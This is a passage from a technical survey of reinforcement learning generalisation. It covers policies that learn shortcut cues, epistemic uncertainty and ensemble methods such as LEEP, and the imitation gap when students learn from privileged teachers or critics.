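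These policies learn by imitation, so training minimises prediction error rather than lost reward, but correlated cues are as hard to tell apart as they are in reinforcement learning. In the brake light example of causal confusion, the policy's own actions turn on the misleading cue, but here they don't.

Xing and colleagues divide the observation into relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera's viewpoint. If $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data, the policy can use $v$ to predict the action. They measure the dependence by the mutual information between the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

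$$\bar I(u, v) = \frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u) + H(v)}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty about a factor. Suppose there are two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, and that viewpoint and task are independent within each. The viewpoint then reveals which dataset an episode came from, which is one bit of information, and the formula becomes

$$\bar I(u, v) = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

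where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two datasets. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, $C = 0$ and the dependence is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, all in combination, $C = 8$ and the dependence is 0.33. The viewpoint still reveals the dataset, but this only narrows eight tasks down to four. The policy has to use the instruction or the objects to work out which of the four to do.

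In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained policies on two datasets that paired different viewpoints with different object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. More variety within each dataset, or less difference between the two, generally reduced the shortcut. One model, which received no language instructions, did not benefit from more object positions.

Adding viewpoints can also make a policy more likely to fail. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, one model's success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero. The data was more varied, but the policy could now identify the task from the viewpoint alone and ignore everything else. When five tasks shared each viewpoint, it had only narrowed the ten tasks down to five.

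They also tested a real robot arm with π0, the model from Zhao and colleagues' pen experiment. The training data showed one object from one camera and another object from a second. When they swapped the cameras, the robot often did the task paired with that viewpoint in training instead of the one it was instructed to do.

| Training data | Success with swapped viewpoints | Shortcut score |
|---|---|---|
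| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 20% | 0.60 |
| Same, plus artificial images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |
| Same two objects, plus a third object from both viewpoints | 75% | 0.00 |

The shortcut score is a human rating of how much the viewpoint led the robot to do the wrong task. Adding the third object worked better than the artificial images, although the training data still showed each original object from only one camera. Each viewpoint now occurred with two instructions, so the viewpoint alone no longer predicted the task.

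### When does varied training data help?

Varied training data helps if it includes cases in which following the misleading cue leads to the wrong action. The CoinRun levels had endless combinations of platforms and enemies, but the coin was always at the end until it was placed elsewhere in a few levels.

An experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates the same point by varying the length of training episodes. In a small grid world, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters, when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had some training without monsters present, and in 200-step tests it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step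 episodes.

Training may also have to separate the cues widely. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner. A larger region helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that an agent heading for the corner still gets close to cheese placed near it, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin usually gets nothing. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' demonstrations at ten table heights did little to help at heights outside that range.

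Engineers can only choose to vary a cue once they recognise that it might matter, and any training set holds many things constant. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models that all fit the data and asking a person to decide whenever the models disagree. In the Pong example, a model that follows the ball and one that follows the opponent's paddle would disagree as soon as the opponent froze. The method fails if all the models learn the same shortcut, and the agent can become too cautious if it may act only when they all agree.

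## Can information be hidden from an agent that sees the whole state?

An agent can fail in a new environment of the same kind as its training environments, even if each observation contains the whole state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) attributes such failures to the agent's uncertainty about how the new environment works. A limited set of training environments is consistent with many possibilities, and no observation indicates which is true. At test time, a fully observable problem therefore behaves like a partially observable one.

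### The zookeeper's map

Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot receives an image of a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters live. It can read the map, or it can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo.

In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map correctly, at least by memorising them. Reading the map then succeeds every time, so training favours it over looking through windows. If the robot misreads one new map in five, it finds the otters in 80% of new zoos, when looking through the windows would have found them in 95%. More practice in the same zoos would not change the robot's strategy, because the map always works better there.

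The map contains all the information the robot needs, so a robot that could read any map would always succeed. This robot doesn't fully know how drawings correspond to enclosures, and a new map doesn't supply that knowledge.

### Guessing the same wrong label

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small clothing images in ten categories. The agent receives an image and guesses its category. The episode ends if the guess is correct. Otherwise, the agent loses a point and guesses again from the same image, up to a limit of 20 guesses.

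They trained an agent on 10,000 images with DQN, a value-based method. To rule out poor exploration, they gave the algorithm the result of every possible guess for every training image. The agent learned a deterministic, memoryless policy. When it guessed wrong on a new image, it received the same image again and repeated its guess.

They compared the DQN agent with two other policies. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried labels in order from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training images, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

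Suppose that, given everything in the training data, a new image has a 60% chance of being a shirt, a 30% chance of being a coat and a 10% chance of being a dress.

| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 8.0 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.7 |
| Elimination | 0.5 |

In 40% of cases, the first policy makes 20 wrong guesses. The best memoryless policy guesses at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being correct. It guesses "shirt" 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%. If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary supervised classification, it would do best to choose the most likely label, "shirt".

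Ghosh (2021), in an article also called *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, describes the same failure in a maze. The agent sees the whole maze from above, so it should never need memory. But if it misjudges a new maze and walks into a wall, it gets stuck there, like a navigation agent with no camera and no memory.

### The epistemic POMDP

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, not from chance in the environment. Let $M$ be a complete description of how an environment works, including in situations that did not occur in training. In the guessing game, each $M$ is a rule that assigns a label to every possible image. Many rules agree on the 10,000 training images but disagree on other images.

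A prior $P(M)$ gives the probability of each environment description $M$ before training. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the evidence $D$ from training to give a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. Ghosh and colleagues use this posterior to define the epistemic POMDP. At the start of each episode, one environment $M$ is drawn from the posterior, and the agent acts in it until the episode ends. The full state is the pair $(M, s)$, but the agent observes only $s$, so $M$ is hidden.

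If the true environment was itself drawn from the prior, then for any policy $\pi$

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big].$$

The left side is the policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time, given the training evidence $D$. The two are equal because the true environment, given $D$, follows the same posterior distribution from which the epistemic POMDP draws its environments. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP therefore has the highest expected test return of any policy.

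That return is an average over every environment consistent with the training data, so the policy may still do badly in the real one. The epistemic POMDP is also only a way to write the objective. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022) points out that it isn't a physical environment the agent acts in.

### Actions that were useless in training

Like any POMDP, the epistemic POMDP can reward gathering information and hedging. Ghosh and colleagues give an example with two equally likely environments and three actions, with these rewards at each step:

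| Action | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best memoryless policy always stays, for the same reason that a memoryless agent in the two-door room should take the safe third door. Combining the best policies for A and B would never produce this policy, because neither ever stays.

Suppose the agent could also observe its rewards and remember them. It could then try switch 1 once, for an average reward of $-0.5$, and afterwards choose the right switch every time. With a discount factor of 0.9, this earns $-0.5 + 9 = 8.5$ on average, compared with 0 for staying and 10 for an agent that knew the environment from the start. An agent that trains only in A has no reason to learn this test, because it can learn to press switch 1 instead.

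Choosing the action most likely to be best can also fail. If an action earns 1 in 99% of the possible environments and loses 200 in the rest, it loses about 1 on average.

Adding randomness everywhere is not a general solution either, because the policy should be random only where it is uncertain. For example, a path might fork ten times, with the goal at either the far left or the far right, and the agent might return to the start after each failure. The best memoryless policy flips a coin at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, so it succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, it would succeed on only 19%.

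### How LEEP approximates the problem

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a realistic game, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains several policies at once:

1. From the training levels, the algorithm draws several new sets at random, with repeats allowed. Each set stands in for one environment drawn from the posterior.
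2. Each policy practises only on the levels in its own set.
3. For each action, the algorithm takes the highest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. The result is the combined policy.
4. PPO updates each policy to earn more reward, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training ends, and the agent then uses the combined policy.

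LEEP acts more randomly where its policies disagree. If one policy goes left 90% of the time and another goes right 90% of the time, the combined policy goes each way half the time, but if both go left 90% of the time, so does the combined policy. LEEP has no memory, so it cannot rule out an action that has just failed.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark with computer-generated levels. They trained on 200 levels per game and tested on new ones. LEEP did better than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about equally well on BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, while LEEP did not. An ensemble without the penalty for disagreement also improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did.

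### Later tests

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compared LEEP with PPO on all 16 games, using half as much training as the original study. LEEP scored higher on only three. The table shows results for six of the games and includes the paper's own method, ExpGen.

| Game (new levels) | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
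| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Some of LEEP's low scores reflect poor learning in training more than difficulty with new levels. On StarPilot, it averaged 5.3 even on its training levels, where PPO averaged 29.0, so it had barely learned the game. Zisselman and colleagues report a similar pattern after training LEEP for as long as the original study did.

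ExpGen keeps the idea of the epistemic POMDP but replaces LEEP's random actions with deliberate exploration. It trains ten policies to maximise reward and another, with memory, to visit as many different states as possible. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a few steps, which may bring the agent to a state where the others agree. In Maze, after training on 200 levels, the exploring policy scored only 1.7% lower on new mazes, while policies trained for reward scored 38.8% lower.

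Memory alone did not produce this benefit. Zisselman and colleagues trained a recurrent policy on 128 mazes with the walls and the goal hidden. It succeeded in 85% of attempts on the training mazes but did no better than random on new ones. They argue that such a policy can use its memory to recognise which training maze it is in, which doesn't help in a new one.

The idea has also spread to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a fixed set of recordings. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of an environment on the same recordings, then trained a policy with memory in simulated episodes, each generated by one of the models. In a simple test with two slot machines, the recordings covered only one machine, which paid out half the time. A standard cautious method,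 which penalises uncertain actions, always chose that machine if the penalty was large enough. The policy with memory briefly tried the other machine and switched to it if it paid more.

On larger tasks, the benefit of memory varied. On one set of simulated walking and running tasks, the policy with memory scored 80.1 and a memoryless version scored 75.8. On another set, the policy with memory scored 64.7 and the memoryless version scored 66.8. The best cautious method scored 83.6 on the first set.

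In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to language models that solve mathematics problems. They trained a model to weigh several candidate answers and change strategy when the rewards do not fit its current one. A small model trained this way averaged 60.3% over four benchmarks, compared with 58.4% for a standard method. But adding a reward for progress to the standard method raised its score to 59.6%, so the Bayesian part accounts for less than half of the gain.

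### The prior is unknown and the ensemble is rough

Test return equals return in the epistemic POMDP only if the POMDP is built from the true prior, which nobody knows. A policy trained under a prior in which an unfamiliar slot machine is always worse will never try it, however well it solves the resulting POMDP. In a toy task, Zhang and colleagues rewarded an agent for repeating a given symbol three times, training it on two symbols and testing it on a third. Standard training failed on the new symbol, while their method learned to try candidate sequences one after another. But the researchers had supplied the list of candidates, including the right answer for the test. The method learned faster with a shorter list, so its success depended largely on a good prior.

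In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) suggest taking the prior from a large model pretrained on many kinds of environment. This would make the agent's expectations more plausible, but it would not guarantee that the prior includes the true environment.

An ensemble is also a crude substitute for a posterior, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge about LEEP's four policies. Adding models can help. On the first set of walking and running tasks, the score was 65.9 with 5 models, 71.6 with 20 and 80.1 with 100. But resampling the training levels cannot produce a kind of level that is not among them. If the coin in CoinRun is at the far right of every training level, it is at the far right in every resampled set. All the policies may then learn to run right, and the ensemble would appear certain because they agree.

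Exploring at test time can also be dangerous. Zisselman and colleagues note that one wrong action can be disastrous in some settings, and suggest having the ensemble estimate the value of each action so that the agent can avoid unsafe ones. When even one failure is unacceptable, a cautious policy may be better, even if it misses some opportunities.

### Making new situations familiar

An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by treating more situations as the same. The zookeeper's windows work in every zoo because an otter behind glass looks much the same everywhere, while each zoo's map is different.

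Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this mathematically. Their agent sorts its possible histories into $N$ groups, called abstract states, and chooses its action using only the current group. After $T$ training steps, the return it loses at test time, compared with the best policy, is at most of the order of

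$$\frac{1}{N^{|\mathcal{A}|}} + (1-u)\,\varepsilon + u + B, \qquad u = \frac{N-1}{T+N-1}.$$

The first term, in which $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, accounts for the harm from merging histories that the agent should have kept apart, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The quantity $u$ is the share of the test that the agent spends in abstract states it never reached in training, and $\varepsilon$ is its error in those it did reach. With 1,000 training steps, $u$ is about 1% for 10 abstract states and 50% for 1,000 abstract states. The bound is therefore lowest at an intermediate $N$. The last term, $B$, covers real differences between the training and test tasks.

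A game of hot and cold on an endless grid illustrates this. The agent observes only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. In training it starts within three steps of the goal, and in one test it starts 50 steps away. An agent that remembered its last four moves and observations made fewer mistakes than one that remembered only one or two. Remembering more than four led to more mistakes again, because many of the longer histories had never occurred in training.

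This agent looked up its actions in a table and moved at random if a history was missing. A neural network might do better by treating an unfamiliar history like a similar one. The bound also assumes that all patterns of visits to the abstract states are equally likely in both training and testing, which may not be true of real tasks. Mustakim and Lehnert suggest that a small number of abstract states is necessary for transfer to larger tasks, but an upper bound on the loss can't prove that, since the actual loss may be far below it. They leave open how an agent could learn a good grouping for itself.

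## What does a policy learn from a teacher or critic that sees more than it does?

Engineers often train robot policies with privileged information from a simulator, such as the friction of the floor, the force at each contact and the positions of hidden objects, most of which a deployed robot can't sense. This reduces the amount of practice a policy needs. A policy that receives the obstacles' coordinates, for example, only has to learn how to act, while one that trains on images must learn what they show at the same time, with only the reward to guide it.

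Engineers mostly use one of two designs. In distillation, they use reinforcement learning to train a teacher policy on the privileged information, then train a student to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors. In an asymmetric actor-critic method, the policy learns from its own observations by trial and error, but the critic, which estimates future reward, also receives the state. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so it never has to supply the state. Neither design changes the deployed policy's inputs, so its best achievable return stays the same.

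### The student learns the teacher's average

Let $\pi_T$ be the teacher's policy, and let $f(s)$ be the student's observation in state $s$. Imitation chooses the student's policy $\pi$ to minimise the cross-entropy

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid f(s))\Big].$$

The student's action probabilities are the same in every state that produces the observation $o$. For that observation, the loss therefore depends only on the teacher's average probabilities,

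$$\bar\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\,\pi_T(a \mid s),$$

where $P(s \mid o)$ is how often state $s$ lies behind observation $o$ in the training data. The loss for $o$ is $-\sum_a \bar\pi(a \mid o) \log \pi(a \mid o)$, and by Gibbs' inequality it is smallest when $\pi = \bar\pi$. The student learns the average of the teacher's policy over all the states it can't distinguish. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this result and call the difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap.

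The average of the teacher's behaviour can be a good policy. In the two-door room, a teacher that knows where the prize is opens each door half the time. A memoryless student that imitates it learns to choose between the doors at random with equal probability, which is the best a memoryless policy can do there. But suppose a teacher steers left round a pillar in some episodes and right in others, for reasons the student can't observe. If the student learns a steering angle by minimising squared error, it learns the average angle and drives into the pillar.

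### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues designed a task called Poisoned Doors to show how bad the average can be. The agent chooses one of four doors. The first has a lock with a ten-symbol code, each symbol being 0, 1 or 2, and the code is the same in every episode. Entering the right code gives a reward of 1, and a wrong one gives 0. The other three doors are unlocked. In each episode, one of them, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and each of the other two gives −2.

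The teacher knows which door is worth 2 and always opens it. The student can't tell the three unlocked doors apart, so it learns to open each with probability one third, which earns on average

$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} = -0.67.$$

A student that always entered the code would earn a reward of 1. The teacher never demonstrates this cautious policy, because in every episode it can see a door that is worth more.

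| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 |
| Imitation | −0.59 |
| Imitation combined with reinforcement learning | −0.17 |
| ADVISOR | 1 |

These scores are for the best of ten randomly chosen settings, which may be why imitation did slightly better than −0.67. Reinforcement learning alone can discover that the unlocked doors lose reward on average, but it then has to guess one of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ codes. Starting with imitation and continuing with reinforcement learning doesn't solve this, because the student first has to unlearn opening the unlocked doors and then still has to guess the code.

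### Why the student does not learn to look

If the teacher never takes an action in any of the states that produce an observation, that action's average probability is zero, so the student never takes it either. The student doesn't learn actions whose only purpose is to gather information the teacher already has, because the teacher doesn't need them.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of a problem from Kaelbling and colleagues. A tiger is behind one of two doors and treasure is behind the other. The reward is $-100$ for opening the tiger's door, $10$ for finding the treasure and $-1$ for listening. If listening always reveals where the tiger is, an agent that listens first gets a total reward of $9$, ignoring discounting. The teacher already knows where the tiger is and goes straight to the treasure, so a student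 that copies it doesn't listen either. The student opens a door at random and gets $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average.

Imitating a teacher that sees more can also waste time. In another example from Weihs and colleagues, an agent that can see only a short distance starts in the middle of a corridor, with the goal at one end or the other. The teacher sees the goal and walks towards it. If the training data covers all positions evenly, the student learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead. The random walk takes 81 steps on average to bring an end into view, and the whole trip takes 91. An agent that picks a direction and turns back if the goal isn't there takes 19 on average.

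Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher could see in a two-dimensional version of this task. Students came close to the best possible policy when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. They did much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further, although the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst students.

### Imitating only where the student can

ADVISOR, the method that solved Poisoned Doors, switches between imitation and reinforcement learning from one state to the next. Its loss in each state is

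$$w \times \text{imitation loss} + (1 - w) \times \text{reinforcement learning loss}, \qquad w = e^{-\alpha D}.$$

$D$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and those of an auxiliary policy. The auxiliary policy has the student's observations and learns only by imitation. If it can reproduce the teacher's action, $D$ is close to 0 and the student imitates. If it can't, $w$ is small and the student learns from reward. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the method switches between imitation and reward.

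When the agent chooses a door, the teacher puts all its probability on one door and the auxiliary policy puts a third on each, so $D = \ln 3$. With $\alpha = 4$, the weight on imitation, $w$, is $3^{-4}$, or about 0.01, so the student learns which door to choose from reward. Once it has chosen the locked door, the correct next symbol is the same in every episode, so the auxiliary policy can learn it from the teacher. $w$ then rises towards 1, and the student can memorise the code by imitation rather than find it by trial and error.

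ADVISOR also helped on tasks that weren't designed around the imitation gap. Agents trained with it reached a given point in simulated copies of real homes in 88.2% of attempts, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning, 76.7% for imitation and 78.2% for a fixed mixture of the two. When the task was to find a type of object, ADVISOR led reinforcement learning by 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training, but reinforcement learning was slightly ahead by the end, at 31.6% to 29.9%.

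ADVISOR needs a reward signal, and some tasks have none. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from human demonstrations how to pick fruit. People judge ripeness partly by touch. A robot that can't feel the fruit would have to turn it and inspect it from all sides, which the demonstrators never do.

One Bayesian method first infers which rewards would explain the demonstrations. The demonstrations don't show how much to penalise exploration, so an engineer has to list the exploratory actions and supply a prior over their reward. The method then uses a simulator in which the hidden facts vary to compute the policy with the highest expected reward under these beliefs.

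The results depended heavily on the engineer's prior. If the reward for listening is $k$ times the reward for the treasure, then at $k = 1$ the agent has no reason to stop listening and never opens a door. As $k$ decreases, the agent listens less and meets the tiger more often. In a larger grid world with image observations, a suitable $k$ matched a hand-written reward, while other values led to too much or too little exploration. The experiments also used the exact formula for updating beliefs, which a real fruit-picking robot would not have. The method makes the engineer's assumption about exploration explicit but can't replace it with data.

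### A teacher that keeps obstacles in view

Both of these methods leave the teacher as it is. Another option is to train a teacher whose behaviour the student can copy. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, subtract a penalty from the teacher's reward wherever the student would act differently:

$$r(s,a) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

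The teacher learns to avoid states where the student can't imitate it, and to act more like the student in the states it does visit. Rendering a camera image at every step would slow training, so a third network learns to predict the student's action from the teacher's observations. The teacher and student also share their final layer, which turns an internal code into an action.

Messikommer and colleagues motivate the penalty with a bound on how much reward the student can lose relative to the teacher. If $\epsilon$ is the average divergence between their actions and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, the loss is at most

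$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

The bound gives a reason to reduce $\epsilon$, though it guarantees little in practice. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$ and a divergence of only 0.0001, it allows a loss of 283, but the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200.

Their most realistic test was a simulated drone that had to follow a velocity command past four pillars. The teacher received its distance to every pillar, so it didn't need to aim the camera, while the student had to find the pillars with a forward-facing camera. Ordinary teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights, but their students often couldn't see the obstacles they had to avoid. With the penalty, the teacher learned to turn the drone so that its camera faced the direction of flight, even though the task reward had no term for this.

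| Training method | Student success, drone | Student success, opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5% | 16% |
| DAgger | 8% | 34% |
| Shared final layer, teacher ignores the student | 38% | 61% |
| Shared final layer, teacher adapts to the student | 46% | 88% |

In the drone task, most of the improvement over DAgger came without changing the teacher's behaviour. Adapting the teacher added 8 percentage points, but the size of this gain is uncertain because the results without adaptation varied by about 11 points over only three training runs. The drone still failed more than half the time.

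The evidence is stronger for the drawer task, where a robot arm could block the camera's view of the handle. Adapted teachers learned to keep the handle visible by grasping it from above or lowering part of the arm. Success fell from 88% to 74% without the penalty in the reward, and to 47% without the direct adjustment of the teacher's actions.

### Hiding the privileged information from the teacher

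A penalty makes the teacher give up some reward for behaviour that is easier to copy. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) instead restricts what the teacher can use. It trains one network to turn the teacher's observation into a code and another to turn the student's into the same kind of code. A single policy learns to act on the teacher's codes and receives the student's at deployment.

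The codes should contain only information that both observations provide. For each pair of observations $i$ from the same moment, let $z_i$ be the teacher's code and $y_i$ the student's. The main training loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i \cdot y_j/\tau)},$$

together with the same expression with the roles reversed. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss separates similar codes. The loss is low if the teacher's code resembles the student's code from the same moment more than those from other moments. A fact that the student can't observe leaves no trace in its code, so including that fact in the teacher's code doesn't help to find the match. Two further terms make matching codes nearly identical and stop changes in the codes from disturbing the policy.

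In the first test, Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach a randomly chosen corner that only the teacher knows. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring cells but the student sees only the three in front of it, so the student has to turn to look for obstacles. The observations in the other two tasks contain many more numbers. In QuarterCheetah, for example, they are partly masked images.

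| Task | Cloning | DAgger | Student-informed teacher | Direct reinforcement learning | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners (success) | 24% | 38% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| TunnelVision (success) | 12% | 15% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| CollectHealth (success) | 28% | 84% | 49% | 78% | 98% |
| QuarterCheetah (return) | −268 | −484 | 721 | 1,824 | 2,510 |

Cloning's 24% in Corners is about what an agent would get by picking a corner at random and staying there. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the same information as the teacher, all the imitation methods matched or approached the teacher's performance, so the missing information was the main cause of their failures.

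The researchers also checked whether the teacher's codes contained the hidden corner. A separate network could predict the corner from the code 25.4% of the time, close to chance, but it could always predict the agent's position. To get this result, the researchers had to block the reward from influencing the codes. When they let reinforcement learning adjust the encoders, the teacher still succeeded every time in Corners, but the student's success rate fell to 28%, presumably because the codes had come to include the hidden corner, which helps the teacher earn reward.

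Direct reinforcement learning also solved both grid tasks, so RAIL's advantage over it appeared only where the observations were harder to interpret. RAIL needs matched pairs of teacher and student observations, which a simulator can provide but separate recordings may not. Mammadov and colleagues don't guarantee that the codes exclude everything the student can't observe.

### A critic that sees the state

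An asymmetric actor-critic method avoids the imitation gap because the policy isn't trained to copy a teacher that sees everything. But the critic can still bias the policy's updates. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that this can happen in a common version of the method, in which the critic sees only the state.

The two-door room shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent can pay 0.1 to look behind the doors before its single try. A policy that has learned to use what it sees earns 1 after looking, before subtracting the cost, and 0.5 if it guesses. Looking changes what the agent knows but not where the prize is, so the state is the same before and after. A critic that sees only the state gives both situations the same value, $V(s)$. Its estimate of what the agent gains by looking is

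$$-0.1 + V(s) - V(s) = -0.1,$$

so training discourages looking. The true gain is $-0.1 + 1 - 0.5 = 0.4$.

The remedy is a critic that receives both the history $h$ and the state $s$. It can distinguish an agent that has looked from one that hasn't. Averaging its estimates over the states that are possible given the history produces the correct value for the policy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(h,s,a) \mid h\big] = Q(h,a).$$

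Baisero reports that this version found better policies, learned faster, or both, compared with critics that saw only the history or only the state.

An unbiased critic is not necessarily a better one, so it was still unclear why seeing the state should help. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) compared upper bounds on the error after a limited amount of training. Their policy acts on a summary $z$ of the history, such as its last few observations. Let $b$ be the belief given the full history and $\hat b$ the belief given only the summary. The two differ if the summary has lost relevant information.

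A critic that sees only the summary learns partly from its own later estimates. This adds an error term to the bound,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{km}\, \|\hat b_{km} - b_{km}\|_{\mathrm{TV}}\Big] \Big\|,$$

where $m$ is the number of observed rewards the critic adds up before using its own estimate, and the outer bars average over the summaries the agent encounters. The total variation distance, marked TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, it is 0.4 between beliefs of 90–10 and 50–50.

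When the critic sees both the summary and the state, this aliasing term disappears. The pair has the Markov property, so the critic can learn correct values even though the policy's summary is incomplete. A second term, which measures how far the beliefs differ along the path of the best policy, also disappears. This fits Gözel's analysis, in which a critic that couldn't observe the current led the policy to a poor setting.

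A critic that sees the state produces estimates that vary with facts the policy can't observe, so the policy's update may fit those estimates less well. This can make another error term larger than it would be with an ordinary critic.

The comparison identifies a source of error but doesn't predict how much an engineer would gain. If the beliefs differ by 0.4 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $m = 1$, the aliasing term is 80, although no return can exceed 10 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof also assumes linear critics and a fixed rule for summarising the history, while engineers usually train neural networks that learn their own summaries. Practical results are a better reason to use the method. Lambrechts and colleagues cite magnetic control of fusion plasma and champion-level drone racing as successes that benefited from training with extra information.

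Privileged information can also train a model of the environment. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) improves a method that learns to predict the privileged information from the agent's history and then trains the policy on its own predictions. The earlier version's encoder received only ordinary observations, which limited how well it could represent the privileged information. The new version adds a second encoder that receives this information during training and guides the first. It improved on the ordinary method more consistently than earlier attempts did.

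### When does imitation beat learning directly?

Imitating a teacher that sees the full state is usually faster than reinforcement learning from images, but it can lead to a worse policy. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches when observations nearly identify the state.

Their condition for successful imitation is a low decodability error. At each step, this is the average of

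$$1 - \max_s b(s),$$

the probability that the student's best guess about the state is wrong. The robot in the corridor, whose belief was 0.75 at position C after one door reading, had a decodability error of 0.25. If the student usually knows the state, it can usually work out what the teacher would do.

Direct reinforcement learning depends on a different condition, called belief contraction. The last $L$ observations must give nearly the same belief about the state as the full history. That belief may still be uncertain, because reinforcement learning doesn't have to match a teacher that sees the state. It can learn whatever action is best under that uncertainty.

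To compare the two, Song and colleagues analysed environments in which each observation identifies the state with probability $1 - \delta$ and may be misleading otherwise. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$. If the environment is deterministic, a student that knew the previous state can work out the current one from its last action, so a single bad reading does little harm. But if the state changes at random at every step, earlier observations may be useless. The student is then uncertain whenever the sensor fails, about once in a 100-step episode, however long its memory.

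For deterministic environments, they proved that a student trained by a method similar to DAgger loses at most

$$\mathcal{O}(\delta) + 2H\sqrt{S}\,(8\delta)^{L/2}$$

compared with the teacher, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ is the number of states, and the total reward in an episode is at most 1. The first term is a fixed multiple of $\delta$ that doesn't grow with the length of the episode. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 100 steps and states, the second term is about 1.4 for a student that uses three observations, which is too high to be informative, and about 0.001 for one that uses six.

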